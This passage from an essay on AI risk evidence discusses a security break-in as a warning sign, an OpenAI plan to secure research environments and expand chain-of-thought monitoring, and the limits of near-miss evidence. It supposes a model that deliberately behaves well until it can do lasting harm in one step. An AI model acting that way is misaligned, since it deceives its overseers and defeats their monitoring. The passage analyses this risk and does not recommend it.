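The Hugging Face break-in supports both sides. Two alerts preceded it, but OpenAI's response to them did not prevent the attack. The attack then served as a warning of worse to come. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published a month later, cites the break-in as a sign of growing risk and sets out plans to secure research environments and expand chain-of-thought monitoring.

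The reply is weakest for a model that deliberately behaves well until it can do lasting harm in one step, since it would produce no near misses. Littlewood and Strigini's 2011 review gives three options for a system that cannot be shown to meet its requirements before use: deploying it with limited confidence, not deploying it, or accepting a less strict requirement early in its life. They regarded the last option as a social and political decision about acceptable risk, which engineers should not disguise by stretching the technical evidence.
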